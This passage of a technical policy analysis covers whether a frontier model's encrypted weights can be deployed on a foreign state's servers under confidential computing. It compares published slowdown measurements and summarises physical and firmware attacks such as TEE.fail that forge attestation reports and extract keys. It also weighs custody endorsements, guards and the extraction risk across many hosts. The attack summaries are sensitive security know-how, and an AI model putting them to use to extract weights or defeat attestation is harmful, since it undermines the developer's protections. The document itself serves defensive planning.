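After a restart, the counter no longer shows how much of the lease has passed, so a stored key needs a trustworthy date or a record that state B can't roll back. Such records are hard to keep on somebody else's machine. Eisoldt and colleagues note that virtual security chips typically store their memory in a file on the host, and that encrypting the file doesn't by itself prevent rollback, in which the host restores an older version. State B could save the file on the first day of a 90-day lease and restore it every 89 days. The VM could prevent this by fetching a signed time from outside at each start, but then state B would depend on whoever signs the time, unless several states shared that job. A stored key without an expiry date needs no clock and keeps working even if someone later refuses to release the key, but the developer can no longer withdraw access.

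### What withdrawal can still achieve

On an ordinary server, withdrawing the key achieves almost nothing, because an administrator can save a readable copy of the weights before the model answers its first question. L is therefore effectively infinite from the first minute, regardless of the contract.

With attestation-gated decryption, a refusal to release the key takes effect within L days if the protection has held. The timer erases the decrypted weights and leaves state B with an encrypted file it can't open, so the developer doesn't need to get the file back. If the developer destroys its own copies of K, no later court order, burglary or change of management can make the file readable again, and the developer still has the original weights. Re-encrypting the weights under a new key is no substitute for destroying K, because state B would still have the old file, which K opens.

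Withdrawal doesn't affect the answers that state B has already collected, a model distilled from them, or weights that somebody extracted earlier. The developer might never learn of an extraction, because a server that leaked its weights last month can still produce a valid attestation report today.

Even if the developer grants a key that never expires, it keeps one source of influence, because it decides who receives the next model and can demand good conduct in return. State B would keep a working but increasingly outdated model, which may be good enough for translating documents but not for defending its networks against newer systems.

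## What confidential mode costs in speed

Confidential mode would slow the model for State B for as long as it runs. NVIDIA advertises 98% of the performance of an unprotected system, while researchers have reported everything from no measurable loss to a 41-fold slowdown. Most of that range comes from differences in the workloads they ran on the GPUs.

Published figures for the slowdown differ partly because papers calculate it in two ways. If an unprotected server generates 100 tokens a second and a protected one generates 80, the protected server has lost 20% of its throughput (its total output per second), but the unprotected server is 25% faster. The losses below are shares of the unprotected speed, except where they are given as added time.

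### Where the delay comes from

A GPU that already holds the weights computes on plaintext at its normal speed. Confidential mode slows it only when data enters or leaves the chip, and answering questions moves little data on or off it. In an example from the blog post *GPU Confidential Computing*, a model with 8 billion parameters reads a 1,000-token prompt, which takes about 16 trillion operations on roughly 4 kilobytes of input.

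Asad and Grunseid traced the remaining delay on their server with eight B200s by running each test with and without protection. Copies between the CPU and a GPU slow down because a single CPU core does all the encryption for that GPU. Large copies ran at about 10 GB/s. Small copies, such as the transfer of a newly produced token, took a fixed 3 to 6 microseconds.

The CPU also has to send the GPU a command for each piece of work, and a model may need hundreds of commands to produce one token. In confidential mode, these commands travel over an encrypted channel. On one B200, sending a command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, so protection added about 12. With all eight GPUs in one confidential VM, the figure rose to about 31 microseconds per command.

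Encrypting NVLink also slows transfers between GPUs. Copies ran 11% to 18% slower, depending on which part of the chip moved the data, and very small writes took about four times as long. The paper reports a 10% loss for all-reduce, the operation that adds up the GPUs' partial results, but the speeds it lists, 185 GB/s without encryption and 156 GB/s with it, imply a loss of about 16%.

These costs combine into a rough model of one step, in which the server writes the next token for every conversation it is handling:

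t′ ≈ t + N × c + x × b / (1 − b)

Here t is the time for an unprotected step, t′ is the time for a protected one, N is the number of commands, and c is the time protection adds to each command. The variable x is the time GPUs spend exchanging data, and b is the fraction by which encryption reduces link bandwidth. If data exchange takes a fifth of the step and b is 16%, the last term adds about 4% to the step time.

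The middle term can be much larger. Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on one B200 with the widely used serving software vLLM. With eight conversations running at once, each step took 4.51 milliseconds without confidential mode and 6.79 with it, so throughput fell by a third. The extra 2.28 milliseconds roughly matches the delay expected from the 185 or so commands that vLLM sends per step, at 12 microseconds each.

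A busier server loses a smaller share of its speed, because each step takes longer while the number of commands stays the same. Asad and Grunseid project that the added time will shrink towards 15% at production loads. Software can also record a long series of commands in advance and launch them all at once, which NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph. In an artificial test with 181 commands per step, protection added 3.7 milliseconds when the CPU sent the commands one by one and only 0.09 milliseconds when it sent a single graph. The formula underestimates the first figure, at 2.2 milliseconds, but correctly predicts that sending fewer commands reduces the added time.

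### Results on Hopper GPUs

The most quoted figure comes from Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*. They found speed losses below 7% for most requests and almost none for their largest model, and concluded that the penalty shrinks as models grow. Several of them worked at Phala Network, a company that offers confidential computing.

The near-zero result may not hold at higher speeds. The large model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama compressed to fit on one GPU, produced only about 2.5 tokens a second on the H100, or one every 400 milliseconds. An extra 2 milliseconds per token would add only 0.5% to that time. A properly tuned server would run the model much faster, so the same delay would be a noticeable share of the time per token.

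Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a similarly small penalty, 4.4% to 7.5%, for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. The penalty fell with longer prompts and more simultaneous requests. They couldn't switch protection on and off on a single server, so they compared two types of rented machine, and some of the gap could come from other differences between the machines.

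Confidential mode slows loading a model much more than running it. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues had one H100 serve three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The GPU could hold only one at a time, so every swap sent a whole model through the encrypted path. The server handled 45% to 70% more requests without protection, although both setups processed requests equally fast once a model was loaded. With a 40-second deadline, the protected server finished half of its requests in time and the unprotected one 70%. With 80 seconds, both finished over 90%.

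The most recent H100 study found larger losses for ordinary serving. In July 2026, Wang, Waqas and Smith tested two models on Google's cloud for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 15.0% and 17.5%. The paper reports these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the speed in confidential mode instead of the normal speed. It also reports that users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token.

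That second finding is weak evidence about a normal service. Mistral-7B received ten requests a second, yet in a separate test the same server levelled off at about 1.5 requests a second even without protection. If the requests were of similar length, the server was heavily overloaded, which would explain why the first token took 280 seconds on average without protection and 341 with it. Requests probably spent most of that time in a queue.

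Wang and colleagues' test of rising load is more useful for planning. The larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, stopped gaining throughput at 32 simultaneous requests with protection and at about 40 without it. At 32 requests, the typical wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 without. A modest loss of capacity can thus make a busy service much slower to respond. They advise reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point and then testing with real traffic.

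In *EnclaveX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) reported the largest slowdown for steady serving of a single model. They ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama on an H200 with short prompts and 128-token answers, and reported a throughput overhead of 35% to 63%. They probably divided by the protected speed, which would make the loss from the unprotected speed roughly 26% to 39%. A 35% loss from the unprotected speed would have made each token take about 54% longer, but they reported 35.2%.

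The table puts these results on the same scale.

| Study | GPU | Model | Serving software | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3 14B, Llama 3.1 70B | vLLM 0.5.4 | One request at a time | 6.9%, 4.6%, none |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 7B | vLLM 0.8.5 | Various prompt lengths and batch sizes | 4.4% to 7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Not stated | 10 and 5 requests a second | 15.0%, 17.5% |
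| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | Own server on PyTorch | Frequent model swaps | 31% to 41% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | TensorRT-LLM | 1 to 64 requests at a time | Probably 26% to 39% |

These studies don't explain why small models lost under 8% in some tests and over 25% in others. One plausible reason is that newer GPUs and faster serving software shorten each step, so a fixed delay from confidential mode takes up a larger share of it. Zhu and colleagues did measure larger losses on the H200 than on the slower H100 for the same models.

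### Results on Blackwell GPUs

Asad and Grunseid report much lower losses on B200s if the operator sets up the software well. Their company, Confidential.ai, has a commercial interest in a low figure, but they also published their worst results and estimated the noise in a single run at about 2 percentage points.

The main test used MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters but uses only about 6 billion of them for each token. The server handled 32 conversations at once, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. In two sessions of repeated runs on eight GPUs, the speed loss from confidential mode was 2.8% and 3.6%. On four GPUs it was 1.5%, because fewer chips had to exchange results. The four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so for this model, at least, using more GPUs than it needs adds encryption work but little speed.

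The length of the answers affects the loss of speed more than the number of GPUs does. On eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048. The GPUs exchange partial results for every token in a prompt while the model processes it, and encryption slows these large exchanges. Once the model starts generating an answer, they exchange results for only one token per conversation at a time. A ministry that uses the model to sort letters into categories would therefore lose more speed than one that uses it to draft reports.

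With answers of only 256 tokens, Qwen3.5, the 397-billion-parameter model that closely matches state B's, lost 11.1% with prompts of about 4,000 tokens and 1.9% with prompts of about 32,000. Asad and Grunseid had divided this model among the GPUs in a way that avoids one of the largest exchanges, so the remaining fixed overhead mattered less as the prompts grew. But MiniMax-M2.7, divided in the more common way across four GPUs, saw its loss grow from 9.0% to 14.5% over the same range.

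Confidential mode slows software far more when the software isn't suited to it. Serving programs usually copy the last token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, that copy makes the GPU wait. On one B200, the standard version of the serving program SGLang lost 34% to 39% of its throughput with an 8-billion-parameter model. At the highest load, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, so it also drew less power.

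Asad and Grunseid moved the copy to a separate thread so the GPU no longer had to wait, and the loss on one GPU fell below 1% in most tests. Comparing 39% with under 1% somewhat overstates the improvement, because the second figure comes from a model with 72 billion parameters, whose longer steps would hide some of the delay anyway. Better evidence is the time per token on a single GPU, which their changes cut from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, the same as without protection. In June 2026 they wrote that the fix was not yet standard in the serving programs people download.

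Confidential mode also makes such problems harder to find, because it switches off the GPU's detailed timers. Some software that relies on those timers to choose its fastest settings then chooses badly. Memory is less of a concern, since the mode reserves about 700 MB of the 183 GB on each B200.

### Why one study found an eightfold slowdown in training

State B might also want to train the model further on its own documents, if the developer allowed it. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that confidential mode made training on four GPUs 8.68 times slower on average, and 41.6 times slower for GPT-2 XL, an old language model with about 1.5 billion parameters.

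They studied data-parallel training, in which every GPU has a complete copy of the model and learns from different examples. After each round, the GPUs average their gradients, the numbers that say how to adjust each weight. They do this by passing pieces around a ring. With n GPUs, one averaging operation takes 2(n − 1) steps, and in each step a GPU encrypts the piece it sends and decrypts the piece it receives. If a round contains k averaging operations, each GPU performs

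4 × k × (n − 1)

encryptions and decryptions. Training software splits gradients into many small batches, since this is efficient without encryption. For GPT-2 XL, k was 142, so four GPUs needed 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations per GPU in every round.

The result differs so much from the Blackwell figures mainly because Lee and colleagues emulated the encryption between GPUs. NVIDIA had not released a driver that let several GPUs work under full protection inside one confidential VM, so they wrote the encryption as ordinary GPU programs. Their method came within 16% of a real H100 in confidential mode, but that check used only one GPU, so it couldn't cover the traffic between GPUs, which caused the slowdown. Hopper's protected PCIe mode doesn't encrypt that traffic, and Blackwell encrypts it in hardware. The blog post *GPU Confidential Computing* wrongly treats the eightfold figure as a measurement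 of real hardware.

The test conditions also increased the slowdown. The GPT-2 models trained on one example per GPU at a time, so the delay was large relative to the computation. When Lee and colleagues made the batches of gradients about ten times larger, the number of transfers fell from 145 to 9, and the slowdown for GPT-2 XL on four GPUs fell from 41.6 times to about 3 times. Their analysis still shows why small, frequent exchanges work poorly over encrypted links.

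On eight real B200s in confidential mode, Asad and Grunseid measured 13% more time per training step for a 41-billion-parameter model and 11% more for a model of similar size that uses only some of its parameters at a time. They summarise the slowdown as 10% to 13%, but their table also lists 24% for the first model with its numbers stored in an 8-bit format. They split each model across the GPUs instead of copying it to each one, so they didn't repeat Lee and colleagues' test on hardware that encrypts the links itself. State B should plan for training to take 10% to 25% longer and run a trial before relying on that estimate.

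### Loading the weights

State B's server has to load 50 GB onto each GPU after every restart. At 10 GB/s, this takes

50 GB ÷ 10 GB/s = 5 seconds,

compared with about 1 second without protection. Asad and Grunseid give 3.5 GB/s elsewhere in the same paper and don't reconcile the two speeds. At the lower speed the load would take about 14 seconds. For the H100, *GPU Confidential Computing* quotes NVIDIA's own figure of roughly 4 GB/s, or 12.5 seconds.

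Extra CPU threads don't speed up loading to a single GPU. With 16 threads, the speed fell from 10.2 GB/s to 5.4 GB/s. But each GPU has its own encrypted session, so eight GPUs can load in parallel if the server gives each one a free CPU core.

Storage will probably limit how fast the weights load. Disks that deliver 10 GB/s in total would need 40 seconds to read the 400 GB file. The VM also has to decrypt the file with the weights owner's key, which would take about half a minute on one core, at about 14 GB/s, or about 4 seconds on eight. These steps can overlap. State B would lose about a minute to a monthly restart, and only an operator who swaps models all day would notice the delay from encryption.

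### What nobody has measured

The studies leave gaps that matter to a host state:

- **A complete restart.** Asad and Grunseid left out the start-up of the confidential VM and attestation. Schambach and colleagues timed attestation of the VM and one H200 at about 1.2 seconds, averaged over 100 runs. But their verifier ran on the same machine, they had stored Intel's certificates in advance, and they skipped some checks that their test hardware couldn't pass. A check of eight GPUs with a key service abroad would take longer.
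- **Traffic between servers.** Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier work that put its speed at about 3 GB/s between protected H100 machines and 40 GB/s between unprotected ones, before adding encryption for the network, which can itself be costly. Splitting a two-trillion-parameter model across servers could therefore be very slow, but these studies contain no test of it.
- **The slowest requests.** Wang and colleagues published averages and medians only. A hospital would also want to know how long the unluckiest one request in a hundred takes.
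- **Long periods without a restart.** Asad and Grunseid rebooted the server before each measurement, because earlier tests could leave a GPU in a bad state. One such run showed a 16% loss where the true figure was 2%. State B can't reboot so freely.
- **Direct encrypted access to the VM's memory (TEE-I/O).** Tinfoil (2026), which sells confidential AI services, expects this feature to remove the transfer cost once Linux and other software support it. That is a prediction by a company with an interest in it.

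### Is speed a reason to refuse?

For state B's plan, one large model that stays loaded on a server with eight B200s, it isn't. The cost depends on how many servers the ministries need. Suppose they would need ten without protection. To deliver the same output, they would need 10 ÷ (1 − s) servers, where s is the share of throughput lost:

| Throughput lost | Servers needed |
|---|---|
| 3% (tuned software, long answers) | 11 |
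| 15% (short answers, or a cautious plan) | 12 |
| 35% (untuned software) | 16 |

One or two extra servers are a modest expense for a model that state B couldn't otherwise have in its own territory. Six would be a serious expense, though one caused by fixable software. The slowdown would be a better reason to refuse if the model needed several servers, or if state B planned to swap models constantly.

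State B's engineers can't fix a slow serving program alone, because it is part of the jointly approved VM image. The developer has less reason to hurry, because state B buys the extra servers needed to make up for the lost speed. State B should test the exact image with its own prompts before it orders hardware, and the contract should set a minimum speed and a deadline for the developer to approve performance fixes.

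## What a host with physical control of the servers can extract

Both sides can measure the slowdown before they sign anything. It is harder for the developer in state A to judge whether state B, which owns the building, could get the weights out of the server. Whether the key is released depends mainly on the CPU's attestation report. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with a server and cheap equipment can forge such a report.

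### TEE.fail

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked the memory protection of current Intel and AMD server processors with a device they built from secondhand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack required physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and state B would have both. The extraction took about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that builds on TEEs.

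On Intel machines with fully updated firmware, the researchers extracted the processor's certification key, which links the processor's reports to Intel. They could then use any computer to sign a report with any contents. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed Intel's standard check at the highest trust level.

The researchers didn't have to break the GPU's attestation. A GPU's report isn't tied to a particular VM, so they could present a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They then ran a programming notebook and the front end of a language-model service with no protection, and NVIDIA's attestation still passed. Both applications relied on dstack, Phala Network's software for running programs in Intel TDX.

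If state B did the same, it could produce a CPU report describing the approved image while running something else. Every value would pass the key service's checks, and the service would send K, the key to the weights, to an unprotected machine.

The researchers didn't copy a commercial model's weights, and some of their targets were test systems, so their work doesn't directly show that a host could steal a frontier model. That conclusion requires only a short inference, though, because they defeated the check that the release of K depends on.

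A second result is almost as serious for the weights owner. The researchers extracted a private key directly from the protected memory of a machine on Secret Network, a blockchain whose nodes all share one master key, and used it to obtain the master key. They did not need the keys that sign attestation reports, so moving Intel's signing keys somewhere safer would not by itself protect other secrets in memory.

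On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from software running inside a confidential VM, despite a newer AMD feature meant to hide the VM's encrypted memory from the host. This didn't let them forge AMD reports, because AMD's security processor signs those itself, whereas Intel's design keeps its report-signing keys in main memory. They demonstrated the extraction only on signing keys. Whether K would be equally exposed depends on how the VM's software handles it, and a cautious developer should assume that it is.

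State B can't avoid the problem by buying newer Intel processors. Intel's security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. The Blackwell server that Asad and Grunseid benchmarked had Xeon 6 processors. Chuang and colleagues estimated that their results applied to nearly all server TEEs then on sale.

### Other attacks on the processor

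Two earlier attacks from autumn 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, also needed physical access and cheap equipment. Intel describes both as specific to its third-generation Xeon servers with the older DDR4 memory. They targeted SGX, an Intel technology that protects single programs instead of whole VMs. Servers with B200s use newer processors, so these attacks matter mainly because they show how fast the field moved. Researchers extended WireTap to the current memory type within a month of publishing it.

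In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to attack AMD's EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP. They extracted the secret from which each chip derives its report-signing keys. An attacker with that secret can forge a valid report for any firmware version, including versions that AMD has not yet released. Shen and Qin assumed an attacker who controls the host's software and can rewrite the server's firmware. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand such an attacker.

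Shen and Qin told AMD about the two halves of their attack in January and April 2026. AMD published a security brief on the first half in May. It replied about the second half that one of its experts saw no need for action, because the attack depends on a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. The attack does depend on that flaw, but the earlier disclosure doesn't help a weights owner. The flaw is in code that AMD builds permanently into the chip, and AMD had relied on attestation to show which machines run safe firmware. Once an attacker has the root secret, an attestation report no longer shows whether a machine's firmware is safe.

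Shen and Qin tested the attack only on Milan, so their result doesn't show that it works on the later generation of EPYC in Gu and colleagues' H100 server. A developer could reasonably refuse to release K to any Milan machine.

| Attack | What the researchers obtained | Access and cost | Products | Maker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Key for forging SGX reports | Physical access, under $1,000, under 45 minutes | Third-generation Xeon, DDR4 memory | Outside the promise |
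| Battering RAM (2025) | Secrets from protected memory | Physical access, low-cost device | Third-generation Xeon, DDR4 memory | Outside the promise |
| TEE.fail on Intel (2025) | Key for forging TDX and SGX reports, plus secrets in memory | Physical access, under $1,000, about 15 minutes | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 | Outside the promise |
| TEE.fail on AMD (2025) | Signing keys from inside a confidential VM | Physical access, under $1,000 | EPYC with Zen 5 | Outside the promise, no firmware update planned |
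| Shen and Qin (2026) | Root secret for forging reports of any version | Control of the host's software and firmware | EPYC Milan | No further action needed |

The makers promise to stop other software attacks, and they fix the flaws that allow them. Shen and Qin list several attacks on AMD processors, including CacheWarp and RMPocalypse, which let a hostile hypervisor corrupt a confidential VM. AMD responded to such attacks with firmware and microcode updates that raise the security version in the attestation report, so a key service can distinguish a repaired machine from a vulnerable one. However, State B's engineers might find such a flaw themselves and keep it secret.

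### Reading the GPU directly

All the attacks in the table go through the CPU. The GPU's on-package memory contains the weights and is a more convenient place to extract them from, but it is harder to reach.

On the H100, the weights are in plaintext in GPU memory. For Blackwell, Asad and Grunseid's account of memory encryption conflicts with the one in *CloakLM*. Chrapek and colleagues also write that the B100 adds memory encryption, but none of the three groups tested it. The weights owner should plan for plaintext weights on Blackwell too until NVIDIA publishes a clear specification or someone measures whether the memory is encrypted.

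Probing this memory would probably ruin the chip, as Gu and colleagues noted, and even a state that could afford the losses would have to explain them. State B's server divides the weights among eight GPUs, so engineers would need to succeed on all eight to get the whole model. If the developer has recorded each GPU's identifier and rejects all others, state B would need approval to replace each ruined GPU. Several such requests in one month would give the developer reason to stop releasing K. A state would probably try TEE.fail first, because it is far cheaper and needn't damage anything.

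Gu and colleagues also list published weaknesses in NVIDIA GPUs, such as electromagnetic emissions that leak information about the workload, and imperfect isolation between users sharing a GPU. Exploiting most of these requires direct access to the GPU alongside the victim. In confidential mode only the VM has that access, so those weaknesses are useful mainly to someone who has already broken into the VM.

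The B300 has an attestation gap that nobody has shown how to exploit. One board can serve several protected VMs with one, two, four or eight GPUs each, and the host's software manages the NVSwitch chips that connect the GPUs. According to *The Serialized Bridge*, a VM can check that these links are healthy, but attestation can't yet cover the program that manages them, its settings or the routes it sets up. The links are encrypted, which should keep a misrouted message unreadable. The developer still has to trust the host for this part of the machine, and would do better to require a server whose eight GPUs all belong to one VM.

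### The makers' position

Intel said that TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reported that AMD took the same position. NVIDIA's white paper also excludes sophisticated physical attacks. So none of the three firms promises the weights owner protection against a host who opens the server.

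According to the Ritual employee's essay, Intel did not give TEE.fail an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Vulnerable processors still count as up to date, so a key service whose release policy requires the latest firmware will accept them. The developer has to decide for itself whether to exclude them, and excluding the generations on Intel's list and AMD's Zen 5 would leave almost no current hardware.

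Schneier (2025) objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to withstand. This misdescribes the makers' documents, which had excluded such attacks for years, but it is a stronger criticism of how companies sell the technology. A developer who reads NVIDIA's promise of exclusive control over the weights could easily conclude that the customer can't get at them.

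The makers can defend the exclusion for public clouds because, as Chuang and colleagues note, they designed server TEEs for data centres, where the operator provides physical security. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control, and a thief would have trouble getting a device onto a memory module there. The operator's own staff could do it, but several people would have to know. The Ritual employee's essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on the technology at Google until 2025. She argued that its purpose is to make forced disclosure of customer data too expensive, because one whistleblower could destroy the company's business.

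Each part of that defence assumes that the operator wants the secret kept. In state B's data centre, the guards work for the party that wants the weights, so they would let the engineers in and keep the developer's inspectors out. State B has no cloud customers to lose, and it can make the operation a state secret and prosecute anyone who talks. The essay similarly argues that Glaze's reasoning depends on a particular legal and business setting and doesn't carry over to machines elsewhere.

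Some deterrence remains. If state A found out, state B might lose access to later models and damage its relations with state A, and its other suppliers would notice. But the forged report looks genuine, so the developer would probably learn of the theft only from a defector, an intelligence service or the appearance of the weights elsewhere.

A commercial data centre in state B would be only somewhat better. Its owner has a reputation to protect but must obey local law. The United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, according to the same essay. These letters demand records and can forbid the recipient to mention the demand. State B could use a similar order to send its engineers to the rack without the developer hearing of it.

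### Firmware recovery and revocation

When a flaw is in firmware, the maker can repair the chip and give it new keys. AMD's design for SEV-SNP shows how. Each chip has a root secret, and the security processor derives a chain of further secrets from it with a hash function H:

s_255 = root secret, and s_(v−1) = H(s_v)

In simplified form, firmware with security version v receives s_v and uses it to derive the key that signs reports. Because H is one-way, someone who steals the secret for version 8 can compute those for versions 7, 6 and so on, but not the one for version 9. Once AMD issues version 9 and the developer's policy rejects all earlier versions, the stolen secret can no longer be used to obtain K.

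Shen and Qin defeated recovery on Milan by obtaining the root secret at the top of the chain. TEE.fail defeats it on Intel by extracting report keys from a fully updated machine. Those keys also change with each security update, but a host that keeps its access can repeat the extraction after each one.

No update removes the underlying weakness, which is that current server processors encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode can't change the memory encryption in existing processors. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers used a stronger method, but it protected at most 512 megabytes, while servers need to protect up to a terabyte. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for new hardware that solves the problem.

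Revoking a compromised chip's certificate is quick once somebody knows which chip it is. Researchers publish their attacks, but a state that has extracted a key from its own server has a strong incentive to keep that secret so the chip's certificate stays valid.

### Endorsements of custody and location

TEE deployments responded to TEE.fail by trying to establish where a machine is and who looks after it, since the attestation report includes neither. For example, Google publishes its compiled VM firmware, and the Ritual employee writes in his essay that he can run it in his basement and get a report that looks like one from a Google data centre.

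Intel's answer is the Platform Ownership Endorsement. It works roughly as follows:

1. When the owner installs a machine, the machine generates an identity number.
2. The owner signs a statement that the machine with this number belongs to it.
3. Intel's certificate for the processor contains the same number, and the machine sends that certificate along with each CPU report.
4. The verifier compares the two numbers and rejects the machine if they differ.

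Resetting the machine to its factory state produces a new number, so old endorsements stop working. After a suspected compromise, a reset prevents a forger with the old key from matching a valid endorsement. The essay described the supporting software as unreleased in the first half of 2026. By September, Sakurai wrote that Intel shipped it with its standard attestation software.

Intel's scheme covers only Intel processors. AMD offers registered cloud companies a signing key that shows a report came from their machines, but other organisations apparently can't get one. Sakurai, of the Japanese firm Acompany, proposes a version that any organisation can use for Intel, AMD and Arm chips. The organisation signs a certificate for each chip's permanent identifier and can revoke it without waiting for the chip's maker. In a prototype, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. Sakurai had no Arm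 hardware and tested the Arm version in emulation.

*Mind the Gap*, by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, compares Intel's scheme with Data Center Execution Assurance, the design from *Proof of Cloud*, which they also helped to write. This design also checks the host's hypervisor, using evidence from a separate security chip in the server. It is harder to install, and Sakurai cites delays of 300 to 550 milliseconds per check. The delay hardly matters for a server that needs the key so rarely.

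These schemes stop a thief from passing off his own machine as part of a trusted fleet. Sakurai's certificate does this even if he has stolen the machine's signing key, because the maker's certificate ties that key to one chip, which isn't on the list. The schemes do little against the host itself. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, and Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach trust the operator for physical security. They also describe a dishonest operator who takes an endorsed machine out of the building. The machine's reports would remain valid until the endorsement expires or somebody corrects the inventory.

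If state B signed the endorsement, it would only be promising that it has its own server. The developer could instead sign an endorsement listing the processor it inspected before delivery. State B could still extract the key from that processor and forge reports that carry the approved identity. But it could no longer use a key from another server, so the developer would know which machine someone has to watch.

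### Guarding the machine

The developer, its government, a contractor or several states together could post guards at the rack, in a locked cage inside state B's data centre. Since TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, occasional inspections wouldn't be enough, and the guards would have to watch the server from delivery to retirement. Sakurai suggests resetting a machine's identity when an organisation installs it, which would protect against someone having extracted its keys in transit.

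Guards couldn't hold off state B's police for long, but they would need only a few minutes to cut the power and raise the alarm. Cutting the power would erase K and the decrypted weights, and the developer, once alerted, could refuse to send K again. This works only if the key service is out of state B's reach. If it runs on the customer's premises, as in NVIDIA's design, it needs guards too. So does any backup VM that holds a second copy of K, because its security depends entirely on the kind of CPU that TEE.fail attacked.

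State B may refuse such guards because they would give foreigners another way to cut off its ministries' model. An agreement could limit when the guards may do this, but it couldn't physically stop them. Physical protection of the weights tends to give the developer more control over whether the model runs.

### A copied model stays copied

If the developer blocks the affected processors a day after a researcher publishes a new attack, any host that hasn't yet extracted K or the weights still has only an encrypted file, unless its server is running at the time. The block works for future requests, but it can't protect weights that a host has already extracted, and neither can a later firmware update, a new certificate or a redesigned processor.

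A bank can limit the damage from a stolen signing key by revoking it and issuing another. The developer can replace K, but it has no way to revoke stolen weights, so the damage shrinks only as better models make the stolen one obsolete. A developer that isn't sure it can trust a host could send it a model one generation behind its best, so that a theft would do less damage.

The number of hosts matters for the same reason. If each of n independent hosts has a probability p of extracting the weights in a given year, the probability of at least one extraction is

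1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 20 hosts independently had a 3% chance of extracting the weights, the chance that at least one extracts them would be 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. The 3% is an illustration, because nobody has data to estimate the real figure.

| Hosts | One year, 1% each | One year, 3% each | Five years, 3% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 14% |
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 53% |
| 20 | 18% | 46% | 95% |

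To keep the yearly risk of extraction across 20 hosts below 10%, the developer would need the risk at each host to be about 0.5%. Since TEE.fail, estimating that risk mostly means judging the host's intentions, because any government can afford the equipment for the attack.

Hosts that use the same processors don't face independent risks, because one flaw can affect all of them. Suppose somebody finds a usable flaw in one year out of ten, and each host then has a 30% chance of exploiting it that year, while in other years nobody succeeds. Each host's average risk is still 3% a year, but the chance of at least one loss in a year falls to about 10%. In a year with a flaw, about six of the 20 hosts would take a copy of the weights on average.

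The Ritual employee's essay contrasts this with tasks where more operators help. If 20 operators run the same calculation, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result. A secret shared with 20 operators is lost if any one of them is dishonest. A developer that wants to serve 20 states might therefore put servers in only three well-guarded places and let the other 17 states connect over the network, but those 17 would then again depend on servers in another country. At a yearly risk of 3% per place, the total risk would be about 9% a year.

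## How the makers and their governments could cut off access

Attacks on the processor threaten the promise to the weights owner, but the promise to the host state that the model will keep running can fail even without an attack. Gu and colleagues write that confidential computing on CPUs and GPUs protects the confidentiality and integrity of data but doesn't address availability. Anyone who controls the host can stop the service.

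This omission is sensible in a public cloud. No encryption can stop a cloud company from unplugging a machine, and a customer who loses one can rent another elsewhere. State B controls the host and has no wish to unplug it. It has to worry about the developer and the makers, and the usual assumptions leave out attacks by the makers too. *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing* (Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg) describes the standard threat model, the list of attackers a design should withstand. All software outside the confidential VM may be hostile, but the manufacturer and everything it supplies count as secure. A maker that deliberately stopped state B's model would therefore be a trusted party doing something the design never tried to prevent.

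Strong encryption and a valid attestation report don't guarantee that state B will keep its access. To judge whether it will, state B has to ask what each maker can do and who could order that maker to act.

### What a maker can do

A maker controls the chips' signing keys, firmware and design, so it can stop the model, forge the evidence that a key service relies on, and possibly read what the chips process. The table separates what makers have documented from what researchers have demonstrated and what people only suspect.

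| Action by a maker | Evidence | Machine already running | Next key release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke a certificate | Documented function | Runs until it restarts or its lease ends | Refused, if the developer's policy checks for revocation |
| Withdraw reference values or let them expire | Expiry dates documented | Same | Refused, if the policy requires valid ones |
| Close a checking service | Makers have retired related products | Same | Refused, unless the developer has another verifier |
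| Withhold firmware updates or spare parts | Follows from signed firmware and export law | Runs until a part fails | Refused, if the policy demands newer firmware |
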